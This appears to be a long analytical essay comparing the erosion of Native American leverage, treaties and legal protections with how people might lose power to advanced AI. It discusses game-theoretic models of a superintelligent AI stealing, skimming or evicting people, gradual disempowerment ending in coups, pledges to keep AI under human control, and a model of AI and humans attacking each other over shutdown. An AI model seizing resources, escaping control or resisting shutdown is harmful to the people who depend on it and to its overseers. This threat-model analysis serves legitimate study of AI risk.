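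Treaties are also a doubtful measure of peaceful trade. Congress abolished treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented the Senate's control over it, so the count would have fallen to zero regardless of what was happening on the frontier. A count of treaties and battles also records the expulsion of the Cherokee as a treaty, although the army carried it out and only a minority faction had signed.

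Government payments for Indian land don't show that the sellers were free to refuse. The payments had reached some $800 million by the twentieth century, a figure that the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* cites alongside Anderson and McChesney's work. But Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of Indian treaties, concludes that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

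Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo modeled how settlers acquire Indigenous land. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats as well as settlement that drives away game or spreads disease. The Indigenous people then choose how strongly to resist. Finally, the settlers offer a price for the land, and if the Indigenous people refuse, open war follows.

Early violence can lower the price settlers pay for land even if war never follows. Suppose a people values its land at 60, has an even chance of keeping it in a war, and would lose 10 in the fighting. Refusing an offer is then worth 20 to them (half of 60, minus 10), so the settlers must pay at least that. If a winter of raids and hunger cuts the people's chance of winning to one in five, refusing is worth only 2. They may now accept 3, and the treaty will look like a peaceful sale.

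In the full model, settlers use less violence when violence costs them more, and more when resistance is costly for the Indigenous people. Outside activists who make resistance less costly reduce the violence and raise the price settlers pay for land. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also find that settlers are less likely to seize land from a people that depends on settler goods, because such a people will accept a lower offer. Dependence may therefore bring peace, though the people still lose the land.

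### Being needed by the state

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, thinks citizens of rich democracies rely on leverage more than they realise. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview.

Duvenaud thinks that people have little direct control over their governments, even in democracies, and that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that liberal democracy is a historical exception that appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution. States that educated and empowered their people became richer and stronger than those that did not.

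If AI did nearly all the work, this pressure would disappear or even reverse. A state could neglect its people's schooling and ignore their votes without falling behind its rivals. Duvenaud expects that people with no income except a government payment would become something like full-time activists, campaigning for a larger share. Governments would then see their citizens as a source of instability, and governments that sidelined them might outcompete other states.

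North Korea and slavery seem to be counterexamples to Duvenaud's claim, because North Korea's rulers need workers and soldiers and still treat them terribly, as slaveholders did the people whose labour they relied on. These cases suggest that the claim holds mainly where people work much better when they are free, as engineers and nurses probably do. Advanced AI would supply that kind of skilled work without anyone having to be free. Democracies also look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners, though pensioners and their working relatives can vote.

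AI could replace workers without replacing soldiers and police, or the other way round. If it replaced only the workers, rulers would still need people to carry out their orders, and those people might refuse to fire on their neighbours. If it replaced only the soldiers and police, rulers would still need human labour but could easily break a strike, leaving workers in a position close to that of enslaved workers. If it replaced both, rulers would gain little from people's cooperation and could easily coerce them. A standing army let settlers use force without fighting themselves, and an automated one would let a government use force without soldiers who could disobey.

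Duvenaud thinks people would probably lose influence gradually at first, perhaps until much of the military is automated, and then face something faster, such as a coup. The main hope in this account is that people would have capable AI of their own to warn them and help them organise. But a government has little reason to permit an AI that is very good at organising against it. Duvenaud suspects that officials would keep fully obedient systems for themselves while everyone else got restricted ones.

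### The objection from comparative advantage

Many economists would reply that people can always find something useful to do. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything gains by specializing in what it does best and buying the rest from others.

Suppose one hour of computing time can produce either a chip design worth $1,000 or a set of accounts that would take a person five hours. If computing time is scarce, using it for the accounts means giving up the design, so its owner could pay the person up to $200 an hour to do the accounts instead. But if another hour of computing time costs only $2, the owner can have both, and would pay the person at most $2 for the five hours, or 40 cents an hour.

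Comparative advantage therefore guarantees some wage, but not one that a person can live on. Duvenaud adds that employers also bear the cost of supervising people and dealing with their mistakes. Few firms would hire a 12-year-old for a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Wiblin thinks mass unemployment could take quite a while to arrive, but he expects that machines will eventually do everything people can do for less than it costs to feed a person. Comparative advantage is still a good reason to expect people to keep jobs for longer than a simple comparison of abilities suggests, as long as computing power stays scarce.

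The principle also assumes that both sides keep what they own. Although it shows that trade is better than no trade, the stronger side may still gain more by taking what the weaker side has. Native hunters had a clear comparative advantage in supplying furs, but this gave farmers no reason to leave them their hunting grounds.

### Thompson's model of trade and theft

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines an AI far stronger than people that gives no weight to their welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

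At first people can punish the AI for theft, for instance by cutting off its electricity. If the AI expects punishment, it buys the zinc, because being punished would be worse for it than paying. But the threat is believable only if punishing the theft would leave people better off than ignoring it.

Next the AI becomes too strong to punish, but rival AIs of equal strength control other places. If it steals everything, people move away and it has little left to take. It may do better to skim, taking a moderate amount each year so that people stay. Call the gain from stealing everything in the first year *S*, the smaller gain in every later year *s*, and the yearly gain from skimming *T*. A discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, gives the present value of one unit received next year, so a patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1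 − *δ*). Skimming is at least as good when:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the discounted loss of next year's takings, and the right side is the extra gain from stealing now. With invented values of *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the AI skims if *δ* is at least two-thirds.

In the third case, a single AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. The same condition applies, because people who have lost everything produce little. Thompson follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output and so taxes them instead of plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

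Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to steal. People can respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, so if it is patient enough, it pays in advance for zinc that people produce later. If it is not, it ignores them. Thompson borrows this idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail. Each protection has at least a rough historical counterpart.

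| What restrains the AI | Nearest historical condition | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Native military power in the early United States; Mapuche resistance | Growing settler populations; railways and better weapons |
| Escape to rivals | Native nations' choice among France, Britain and the United States | France's departure in 1763; the end of British military support after 1815 |
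| A lasting stake in output | France's interest in a steady supply of furs | Settlers who wanted the hunting grounds as farmland |
| Trade on credit | Traders' advances of goods against the next season's furs | Creditors' use of the debts to obtain land |

Escape worked best when a nation could change allies without leaving home. Fleeing worked much less well, because a people that fled lost its land and the rival power might not want to take them in. Sitting Bull led a large group of Lakota into Canada in 1877, but the Canadian government refused to give them a reserve, and hunger drove most of them back within a few years. In Thompson's model, rivals compete for people because people produce something. AI systems that did not need human output would have no reason to take in refugees.

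Credit did not reliably protect Native suppliers either. A trader who advances goods wants the supplier to bring in furs next year, but a government that wants land may prefer that the supplier default. Jefferson wrote privately in 1803 that the government should be glad to see influential Native people fall into debt, because they would then be willing to give up land to pay off what they owed.

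Thompson also treats humanity as a single player that can flee or withhold its output. But a capable AI could make separate offers to people, as government agents did to landowners in Te Rohe Pōtae, and the first people to accept would weaken everyone else's threat to do either.

Even where the model's protections hold, they mostly protect production rather than self-government. Thompson acknowledges that the AI in the third case could be a slave owner, giving people food, medical care and education as far as this raised their output. This would be better than extinction, but they would have no practical autonomy.

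### When the stronger party wants land or energy

Thompson's third case depends on the assumption that theft ruins future production. Zinc stops arriving if nobody has a reason to mine it. But land, rivers and sunny plains stay productive after their owners have gone.

Suppose an AI could either tax the people on some land for 40 a year, or spend 100 in the first year evicting them and then earn 60 a year by covering the land with solar panels. If the AI is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, taxation is worth 80 to it and eviction −40, so it lets them stay. If it is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, taxation is worth 400 and eviction 440, so it evicts them. Patience can therefore endanger people who are merely in the stronger party's way, even though it protects those whose work the stronger party wants. Similarly, an expensive conquest could be worthwhile for settlers who meant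 to stay for generations but not for a visiting trader.

Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might pay it to stop, and they would have reason to offer more for greater harms. This follows Ronald Coase's argument that the two sides can bargain over such harms if the costs of bargaining are low enough. But people can pay only if they own something the AI wants and cannot simply take.

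An AI might also leave people alone because it could get energy more easily elsewhere. It would then gain little by taking from them, so even slight leverage would be enough to protect them. Some tribes had a similar kind of safety. According to research by the economist Christian Dippel, described in a Hoover Institution essay, the government forcibly moved tribes to reservations that it thought contained no gold or silver. Such land was easier to keep, but only until others wanted it. An 1868 treaty had guaranteed the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877.

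## Why promises weaken as the gap in power grows

A weaker party needs a promise most after it has lost its leverage, because until then the stronger party has its own reasons to leave it alone. The treaty that guaranteed the Sioux the Black Hills lasted less than nine years. Some governments never meant to keep such promises, but even a promise that both sides made sincerely can fail if one side will later be able to break it and will gain by doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

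### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a broken promise is dead and cannot retaliate.

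Fearon also models a rivalry in which one side is growing stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Indigenous nation and a young settler state both claim a hunting ground that yields 10 a year. Each side values next year's yield at 90 percent of this year's, so the yield from now on is worth 100 in total. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would keep the land.

1. The nation has a 70 percent chance of winning today. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 to the nation (70 percent of 100, minus 10) and 20 to the state.
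2. A permanent split of 6.5 a year for the nation and 3.5 for the state would be worth 65 and 35. Both sides would prefer this to war.
3. By next year the state will have grown, and the nation's chance of winning will be only 20 percent. War will then be worth 10 to the nation, so the state can offer it just 1 a year and expect it to accept.
4. The nation can see this coming. Even if the state gives up the whole of this year's yield, peace is worth only 19 to the nation: 10 now, plus 90 percent of the 10 it can expect afterwards.
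5. The nation does better to fight now, although both sides would have preferred the split.

In general, the declining side attacks when:

*δp₂ − p₁ > c*(1 − *δ*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *δ* is the discount factor, and *c* is the declining side's cost of war, measured in years of yield. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.42 and the right-hand side is 0.01.

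Neither side in this example lies or misjudges the other, and Fearon stresses that the problem arises even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. Many Native nations had to accept such terms in later treaties.

Giving up land can create the same problem, because land is a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Powell (2006) shows that all of Fearon's cases share one basic mechanism. Treaties that ceded land to settlers probably worked similarly, since each one left settlers better placed to press for the next.

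The weaker side can sometimes prevent the shift in power. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro, who argue that a state can deter a rival's military build-up if it can see the build-up coming. This argument fits weapons programmes better than settlement. Settler numbers grew visibly through births and immigration, and no Native nation could stop that growth by threatening the United States.

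### What it costs to break a promise

Governments dealing with weaker peoples rarely had a sheriff above them, but they could still lose something by breaking their word. Breach cost is whatever the stronger party loses by breaking a promise, through courts, voters, allies or damaged trust. It adds a term to the leverage inequality:

*value of cooperation + cost of coercion + breach cost > value of what the stronger party could take*

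In the earlier example, land worth 100 was at first safe without any promise. A generation later, cooperation was worth only 10 and coercion cost 30. If that 30 didn't include any cost of breaking a promise, taking the land was worth 60 more than cooperating, so a promise could protect the land only if breaking it cost at least 60.

The state could therefore make and keep its promise easily in the first generation, so its good behaviour then would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

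As a weaker party loses leverage, breaking promises to it also tends to become less risky, because the people who gave it leverage were often the same ones who could punish a breach. Britain could make it riskier for the United States to break treaties with Native nations by arming them, but it stopped doing so after 1815. A people that has lost its allies and military strength has to rely on courts, voters or public opinion within the stronger party. These may still protect a people that is weak, though they can fail for other reasons.

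Treaties can even make some peoples less safe. *First They Came for the Others* (2026), a formal model of divide-and-conquer, treats a non-aggression treaty as a penalty for attacking, added to what the attacker would lose anyway. The treaty protects the people that signs it, but that people then has less to fear and less reason to help its neighbours, especially if helping them would break the treaty. This makes an attack on the neighbours more likely.

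Some Native leaders saw the danger of separate deals. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and others had allied as the United Indian Nations, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. The alliance told Congress that it would regard land treaties as void unless the whole alliance agreed to them.

### Six hundred treaties

If promises depend on power, treaties should have become worse for tribes as the United States grew stronger. Spirling (2012), in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, tested this on almost 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. Spirling used software to measure how similar the documents were by comparing short runs of characters, which took account of word order. A scaling method then placed similar documents close together.

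The treaties differed mainly along one scale, from less to more harsh, judged by the land and resources that tribes had to give up. Spirling worked out what the scale measured from the words typical of each end and from where well-known treaties fell on it.

US treaties with American Indians became harsher in the 1820s, according to Spirling's research summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). This fits the loss of Native leverage after Britain withdrew its support. Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska reference site, likewise describes treaties after 1812 as a way to get land in what was effectively a buyer's market.

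Historians have often treated 1871 as the turning point because Congress ended treaty-making that year. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, Congress declared that no tribe would be "acknowledged or recognized as an independent nation" with which the United States could make a treaty. It agreed to honour the treaties already ratified, but a tribe without a treaty could no longer get one. The government kept negotiating agreements with tribes, which both houses now had to pass as ordinary laws.

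Spirling found little evidence that the 1871 reform affected the terms tribes received. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. His evidence supports a narrower claim, because the reform changed which Americans approved a deal and gave tribes no new way to enforce one. The terms were also so harsh by then that they had less room to get worse. Finally, Spirling's scale measures what tribes agreed to give up, not whether the government kept its promises.

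### The Black Hills

The Sioux made their treaty from a position of strength. In 1866 and 1867, the Sioux leader Red Cloud fought a war to keep settlers off land that an earlier treaty had recognised as Sioux territory. A writer in 1904 called the peace that followed the only one in which the United States had conceded everything its enemy demanded. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980).

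The Fort Laramie treaty of April 1868 reserved a large area west of the Missouri River for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The United States promised to keep outsiders off the land and to provide food rations for four years. The Sioux also kept the right to hunt in certain areas outside the reservation. No later sale of reservation land would be valid unless at least three-quarters of adult Sioux men signed it. This requirement should have made it much harder for the government to get the land by pressuring a few chiefs.

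In 1874 miners travelling with an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Black Hills. At first the army tried to keep prospectors out, and that September General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to use force against them. But he also said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights. In 1875 a government commission offered to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million.

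By November 1875 President Ulysses Grant had decided that the army should stop resisting the miners. Sheridan wrote that the decision was "confidential" and that troops should carry it out "quietly". The secrecy suggests that officials expected an open breach to harm them in some way.

The next month the government ordered Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by 31 January or be treated as enemies. They had a treaty right to hunt there, and the severe winter made the journey impossible. The army went after them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, leaving them dependent on government food.

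The Sioux's right to rations expired in 1872, but Congress kept paying for them. In August 1876 it passed a law ending the payments unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. Commissioners arrived the next month with an agreement already written. They ignored the rule that three-quarters of adult men had to sign, presented the agreement only to chiefs and leading men, and got signatures from 10 percent of adult men.

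Congress made this "agreement" law on 28 February 1877, taking well over 7 million acres in exchange for rations for as long as the Sioux needed them. The consent rule failed because the government it was meant to restrain also decided whether to follow it. The government still collected signatures, probably because something that looked like a sale was easier to defend.

The Sioux could not challenge the taking of the Black Hills in court until Congress let them sue in 1920, and the Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942. They tried again before the new Indian Claims Commission, lost in 1954, got the case reopened, and won a preliminary ruling in 1974. On appeal in 1975, the Court of Claims called the affair a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings", but held that its 1942 dismissal barred the constitutional claim and any interest. Congress allowed a new hearing in 1978, and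 in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the government owed just compensation for taking the hills.

The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus simple interest at 5 percent a year. The interest came to about $88 million, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. If it had been compounded annually, the total award would have been about $2.6 billion.

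The long delay made the breach cheap. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a payment of $105 million in 1980 was worth about $700,000 in 1877. The commission of 1875 had offered more than eight times as much. Even if members of Congress had known that the country would one day have to pay, they would have had little financial reason to keep the treaty.

The Sioux refused the money because they had never offered the land for sale, and accepting payment would have amounted to selling it (PBS, 2011). The Interior Department has invested the money for them. Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*, puts the original sum at $102 million and reports speculation that it has grown to more than $1 billion. Teaching American History puts it above $2 billion. The balance has never been public, and Oglala Sioux leaders asked the department to reject a journalist's request for it, arguing that publicity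 would help people pressure the tribes to pay out the money.

A court award to the Sioux required the government to pay for the Black Hills but not to return them. A remedy like that lets a rich enough government buy its way out of a promise. The Sioux have refused the money, which keeps their land claim alive at great sacrifice to some of the poorest communities in the country.

### Governments and their own settlers

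Some treaties failed even though the federal government tried to keep them. In the 1780s the United States feared a war with the tribes and sent troops under Josiah Harmar to remove settlers from treaty land. Harmar evicted some, but *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* reports that more kept coming. State governments could also undermine federal promises, as Georgia did when it extended its laws over the Cherokee Nation (Crepelle 2025).

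These failures differ from the commitment problem because the government that made the promise had not changed its mind. Serious consequences for breaking a treaty do little good if they fall on the national government while settlers and states are the ones breaking it. In the 1780s, when the army was tiny, the government may have been unable to stop them.

Later governments are harder to excuse in the same way. Enforcement takes money and can lose votes, and how much a government spends on it depends partly on what it stands to lose. Evicting intruders from tribal land was cheaper than fighting a war while tribes could still start one, but after that, evictions mostly brought complaints from voters.

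The Black Hills show how hard it can be to separate a government's inability to keep a treaty from its unwillingness. The army tried for more than a year to keep prospectors out, though one historian called its efforts "feeble". Grant gave up because he thought resistance only made the miners more eager, but more of them came after the army withdrew. A president who expected a heavy penalty for breaking the treaty would probably have sent more troops.

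### Promises to keep humans in control of AI

Companies and governments are promising to keep people in control of AI. These promises are fairly easy to make now, because companies still need human staff and governments still need human soldiers and taxpayers. It matters more who could revoke the promises later, and what they would lose by doing so.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft is about keeping people in meaningful control, and Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft also bans certain actions, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control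 over AI development*).

Microsoft could rewrite or withdraw the code without anyone else's permission, though it would probably lose some trust among customers, employees and regulators. Publishing the code increases that loss a little, because outsiders can see if the text changes. But a company can present a weaker version as an update, and competition may give it a reason to do so, because keeping the promise will cost Microsoft more if rivals sell less restricted models.

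Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports a bolder pledge by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of consumer AI at Microsoft. He said in a December 2025 interview that the company would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", and called this a novel position in the industry. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* sets out a similar aim of building carefully limited systems without a high degree of autonomy.

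Microsoft itself would decide whether a system was dangerous enough to trigger the pledge, and later managers could decide differently. The pledge would also be most expensive to keep just when it mattered, since a system capable of escaping control would probably be worth a great deal of money. Similarly, the Fort Laramie treaty became much harder for the United States to keep after miners found gold.

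The American and Chinese governments have made vaguer promises about much higher stakes. Their AI talks in May 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders did agree to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

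Trump and Xi went further in November, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

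Either president could abandon this understanding without a vote or an announcement. The main risk would be that the other country might then automate its own forces. That could be a serious deterrent, but only if each side could detect a breach. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is still "involved", and a foreign government would struggle to distinguish such approval from real control.

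An agreement between two governments to keep their militaries under human control might protect their citizens, but the citizens are not parties to it. If both governments came to see human soldiers as a handicap, they could release each other from the agreement. Britain and France promised each other in 1843 not to take possession of Hawaiʻi, but their promise did not stop the United States fifty years later.

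A powerful party might have more to lose by breaking a promise when it has powerful rivals. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that rivalry between empires, rather than treaties, protected Native nations for two centuries, and applies the lesson to mathematicians dealing with AI companies. It recommends that mathematicians cooperate with companies that respect the mathematicians' rules, refuse those that don't, and prefer two powerful companies to one, even a well-behaved one.

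This is a good way to penalize broken promises without a court. But it works only while the companies want something from mathematicians and enough mathematicians are prepared to refuse together.

### Which bargains with AI would be credible

People and AI systems may one day need to make promises to each other, and people are still the stronger party. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between humanity and capable AI systems with different goals, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each cell of the table is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

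| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects people to shut it down or reprogram it.

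People could promise the AI basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, but Salib and Goldstein think the AI would have little reason to believe the promise. The protections benefit the AI at people's expense, so people would gain by taking them back. If the AI were becoming more powerful, people would also have a reason to attack it while they still could, like the declining side in Fearon's problem.

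Such protections might not bring peace even if the AI believed in them. Suppose a one-sided attack by people yields a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make the AI obey, people would have to give it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. People would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone, so no division of the 3,999 would satisfy both sides.

A contract in which people and AI promised never to disempower each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Small trades, such as people providing computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, are more credible. A court could enforce them, both sides would gain, and an attack would end the prospect of further trades. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

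These trades would keep the peace mainly by making cooperation more valuable, since neither side would lose much by breaking any one small contract. With the payoffs in the table, a surprise attack would remain worthwhile unless trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Even then, being the only side not to attack would be the worst outcome, so each side would attack if it expected the other to, and both would still need some reason to expect peace.

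Salib and Goldstein make a good case that trade could reduce the risk of violent conflict while people still have something to sell, but it is less clear that trade would protect self-governance. A promise to leave people in charge of their societies is much more like an unenforceable contract than the sale of a cure. Native hunters and French traders exchanged furs for goods for generations, but that trade gave the hunters no way to enforce a promise about their land.

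## How legal protection of tribal self-government was narrowed in the United States

A people that can no longer fight a stronger power may still be able to sue, but tribes in the United States have had to bring their claims in American courts. Presidents choose the Supreme Court's justices, and a ruling takes effect only if officials carry it out. Although American judges have sometimes supported tribes in strong terms, tribes have lost much of the legal protection they had in the early nineteenth century.

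They lost it in four main ways:

1. Non-enforcement: a rule stays in force, but officials don't carry it out.
2. Reinterpretation: judges read a treaty, statute or earlier ruling more narrowly than before.
3. New legislation: Congress overrides the rule.
4. Land transfer: outsiders acquire land inside a reservation, and their presence later becomes a reason to move jurisdiction away from the tribe.

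### The Cherokee cases

In 1830 Georgia passed a law that extended its authority over Cherokee land and abolished the Cherokee government. Any Cherokee who kept governing risked four years in prison, and no Cherokee could testify in court against a white person. The Cherokee had chosen a policy of peace and modelled their government on the American one, so they sued (Williams, 1983, *From Independence to Wardship*).

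The Cherokee sued Georgia directly in the Supreme Court, which can hear disputes between a state and a foreign state. In Cherokee Nation v. Georgia (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the treaties recognised the Cherokee as a state, but he concluded that they were not a foreign one. The Constitution's clause on Congress's power over trade lists foreign nations, the states and Indian tribes separately, which suggested to Marshall that tribes were not foreign nations. He called them "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States with that of a ward to a guardian. Because the Cherokee were not a foreign state, the Court refused to hear the case.

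This reinterpreted the Cherokee treaties. The Cherokee had accepted American protection in them, but Williams points out that small states often gave a stronger neighbour control of their foreign affairs in return for a guarantee of self-rule at home. Two justices dissented on similar grounds, arguing that a people with its own government stays sovereign unless it expressly gives up that right. Marshall had already limited tribes' ownership of their land in Johnson v. M'Intosh (1823).

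Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived among the Cherokee, brought a second case to the Court. He had refused to swear allegiance to Georgia, and a Georgia court had sentenced him to four years in prison. In Worcester v. Georgia (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Marshall now read the treaties much more generously, writing that "protection does not imply the destruction of the protected".

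Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. South Carolina was threatening to secede over tariffs, and Jackson could not risk alienating another southern state. Williams suggests that Jackson kept the other southern states loyal by promising them Indian removal, but adds that this needs more research.

The judgment was also narrower than its reasoning. It overturned the missionaries' convictions but did not order Georgia to leave Cherokee land. The Court then adjourned, so it could not act further until the following year. In January 1833 Georgia's governor released Worcester, who had agreed to drop the case. The Cherokee could not continue the case because they were not a party to it.

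In December 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the East. More than 15,000 Cherokee signed a petition against it, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 the army began forcing about 16,000 people to move west, and by a common estimate 4,000 of them died. The Worcester ruling still stood, but even if Jackson had enforced it fully, it would have protected the Cherokee only from Georgia, because it left the federal government free to negotiate their removal.

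### Plenary power

Marshall had described tribes both as self-governing nations and as wards. For the rest of the century, according to Williams, courts and officials mostly ignored the first description and built on the second.

The change was clearest in criminal law. In 1883 the Supreme Court overturned the federal murder conviction of Crow Dog, a Lakota man who had killed another Lakota. His people had already settled the matter by having his family compensate the victim's family. The Court held that the tribe still had authority over such crimes. Congress responded in 1885 with the Major Crimes Act, which gave federal courts jurisdiction over murder and six other crimes between Indians on reservations.

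Two men accused of murder on a California reservation argued that Congress had no power to pass this law. In United States v. Kagama (1886), the Court agreed that the Constitution's trade clause did not supply the power, but it upheld the law. The justices reasoned that the tribes were weak and dependent, and that from this "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power". They acknowledged that the government's own dealings had caused much of the weakness, so under their reasoning the United States could weaken a tribe and then use the weakness to justify governing it.

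Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1903) extended this power to treaties. Like the Sioux treaty, the 1867 treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache made any sale of reservation land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a deal to divide the reservation. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf and others said the commissioners had used fraud and collected too few signatures. Congress approved a revised version in 1900 without asking the tribes again, and settlers began arriving the next year.

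The Court held that Congress could override the treaty even without enough signatures, so it did not rule on whether there were enough. Under this doctrine, called plenary power, Congress has near-complete authority over tribes, including authority to break treaties with them. The justices added that courts had to presume Congress had acted in good faith.

Lone Wolf made it much easier for Congress to break an Indian treaty, since Congress no longer had to fear that a court would block it. The Sioux decision of 1980 restored some deterrent by letting courts question Congress's good faith and award money, but an award still would not stop Congress from taking the land.

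### Allotment and its later effects

Until the late nineteenth century, tribes generally owned their reservations in common. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided them into private plots, with 160 acres for the head of a family and less for everyone else. According to Origins, a history magazine, the government then sold the "excess" land to white settlers. The Act at first exempted several nations, including the Cherokee and the Creek, but Congress extended allotment to them in 1898.

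The Act's sponsor, Senator Henry Dawes, thought common ownership held Native people back because it left them without selfishness, which he considered the basis of civilisation. Yet he had just visited the Cherokee, whose chief reported that every family had a home and that the nation had built its own schools and hospitals. Settlers and new western states also stood to gain a great deal of land from the Act.

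Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Most of the lost land had been classed as "excess". Much of the rest was lost after individual owners received full title and could sell their plots or lose them for unpaid taxes.

Allotment also left many reservations with large numbers of residents who did not belong to the tribe. On the Suquamish tribe's Port Madison Reservation in Washington State, outsiders owned 63 percent of the land by the 1970s. Nearly 3,000 outsiders lived there, along with about 50 members of the tribe. When tribal police arrested one of these outsiders, Mark Oliphant, for assaulting an officer, he argued that the tribe could not try him.

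In Oliphant v. Suquamish Indian Tribe (1978), the Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 2 that tribes could not try non-Indians for crimes unless Congress allowed it. No treaty or statute had expressly taken this power from the Suquamish. The majority inferred the limit from the tribes' dependent status and from what officials had assumed for much of American history. Congress has since restored some of this power, chiefly for domestic violence cases.

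Non-members cannot vote in tribal elections, so there is a reasonable case against letting a tribe imprison them. But states routinely try visitors who cannot vote in their elections, and a tribe that cannot punish most of the people on its reservation has trouble keeping order. Federal policy had also brought many of the non-members onto reservations.

Montana v. United States (1981) relied on allotment more directly. The Court held that the Crow generally could not regulate hunting and fishing by non-members on land that non-members owned inside the Crow reservation. It reasoned that Congress had meant allotment to end tribal government eventually, so it could hardly have expected non-members who bought allotted land to be subject to that government. Congress abandoned that aim in 1934, but land sales made under allotment still determined who could regulate.

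Buying land back does not necessarily restore a tribe's authority over it. In the 1990s the Oneida Indian Nation bought parcels of its historic reservation in New York and argued that the city of Sherrill could not tax them. The Supreme Court ruled for the city in 2005, largely because non-Indians had owned and governed the area for about two centuries.

### McGirt, Castro-Huerta and Brackeen

The Creek, or Muscogee, gave up their eastern homeland in the 1830s in return for a permanent one in what is now Oklahoma. In 1997 Oklahoma convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of sexually abusing a child on that land. He later argued that the state had no right to try him, because the Major Crimes Act reserves serious crimes by Indians on reservations for federal courts. The case therefore depended on whether the Creek reservation still existed.

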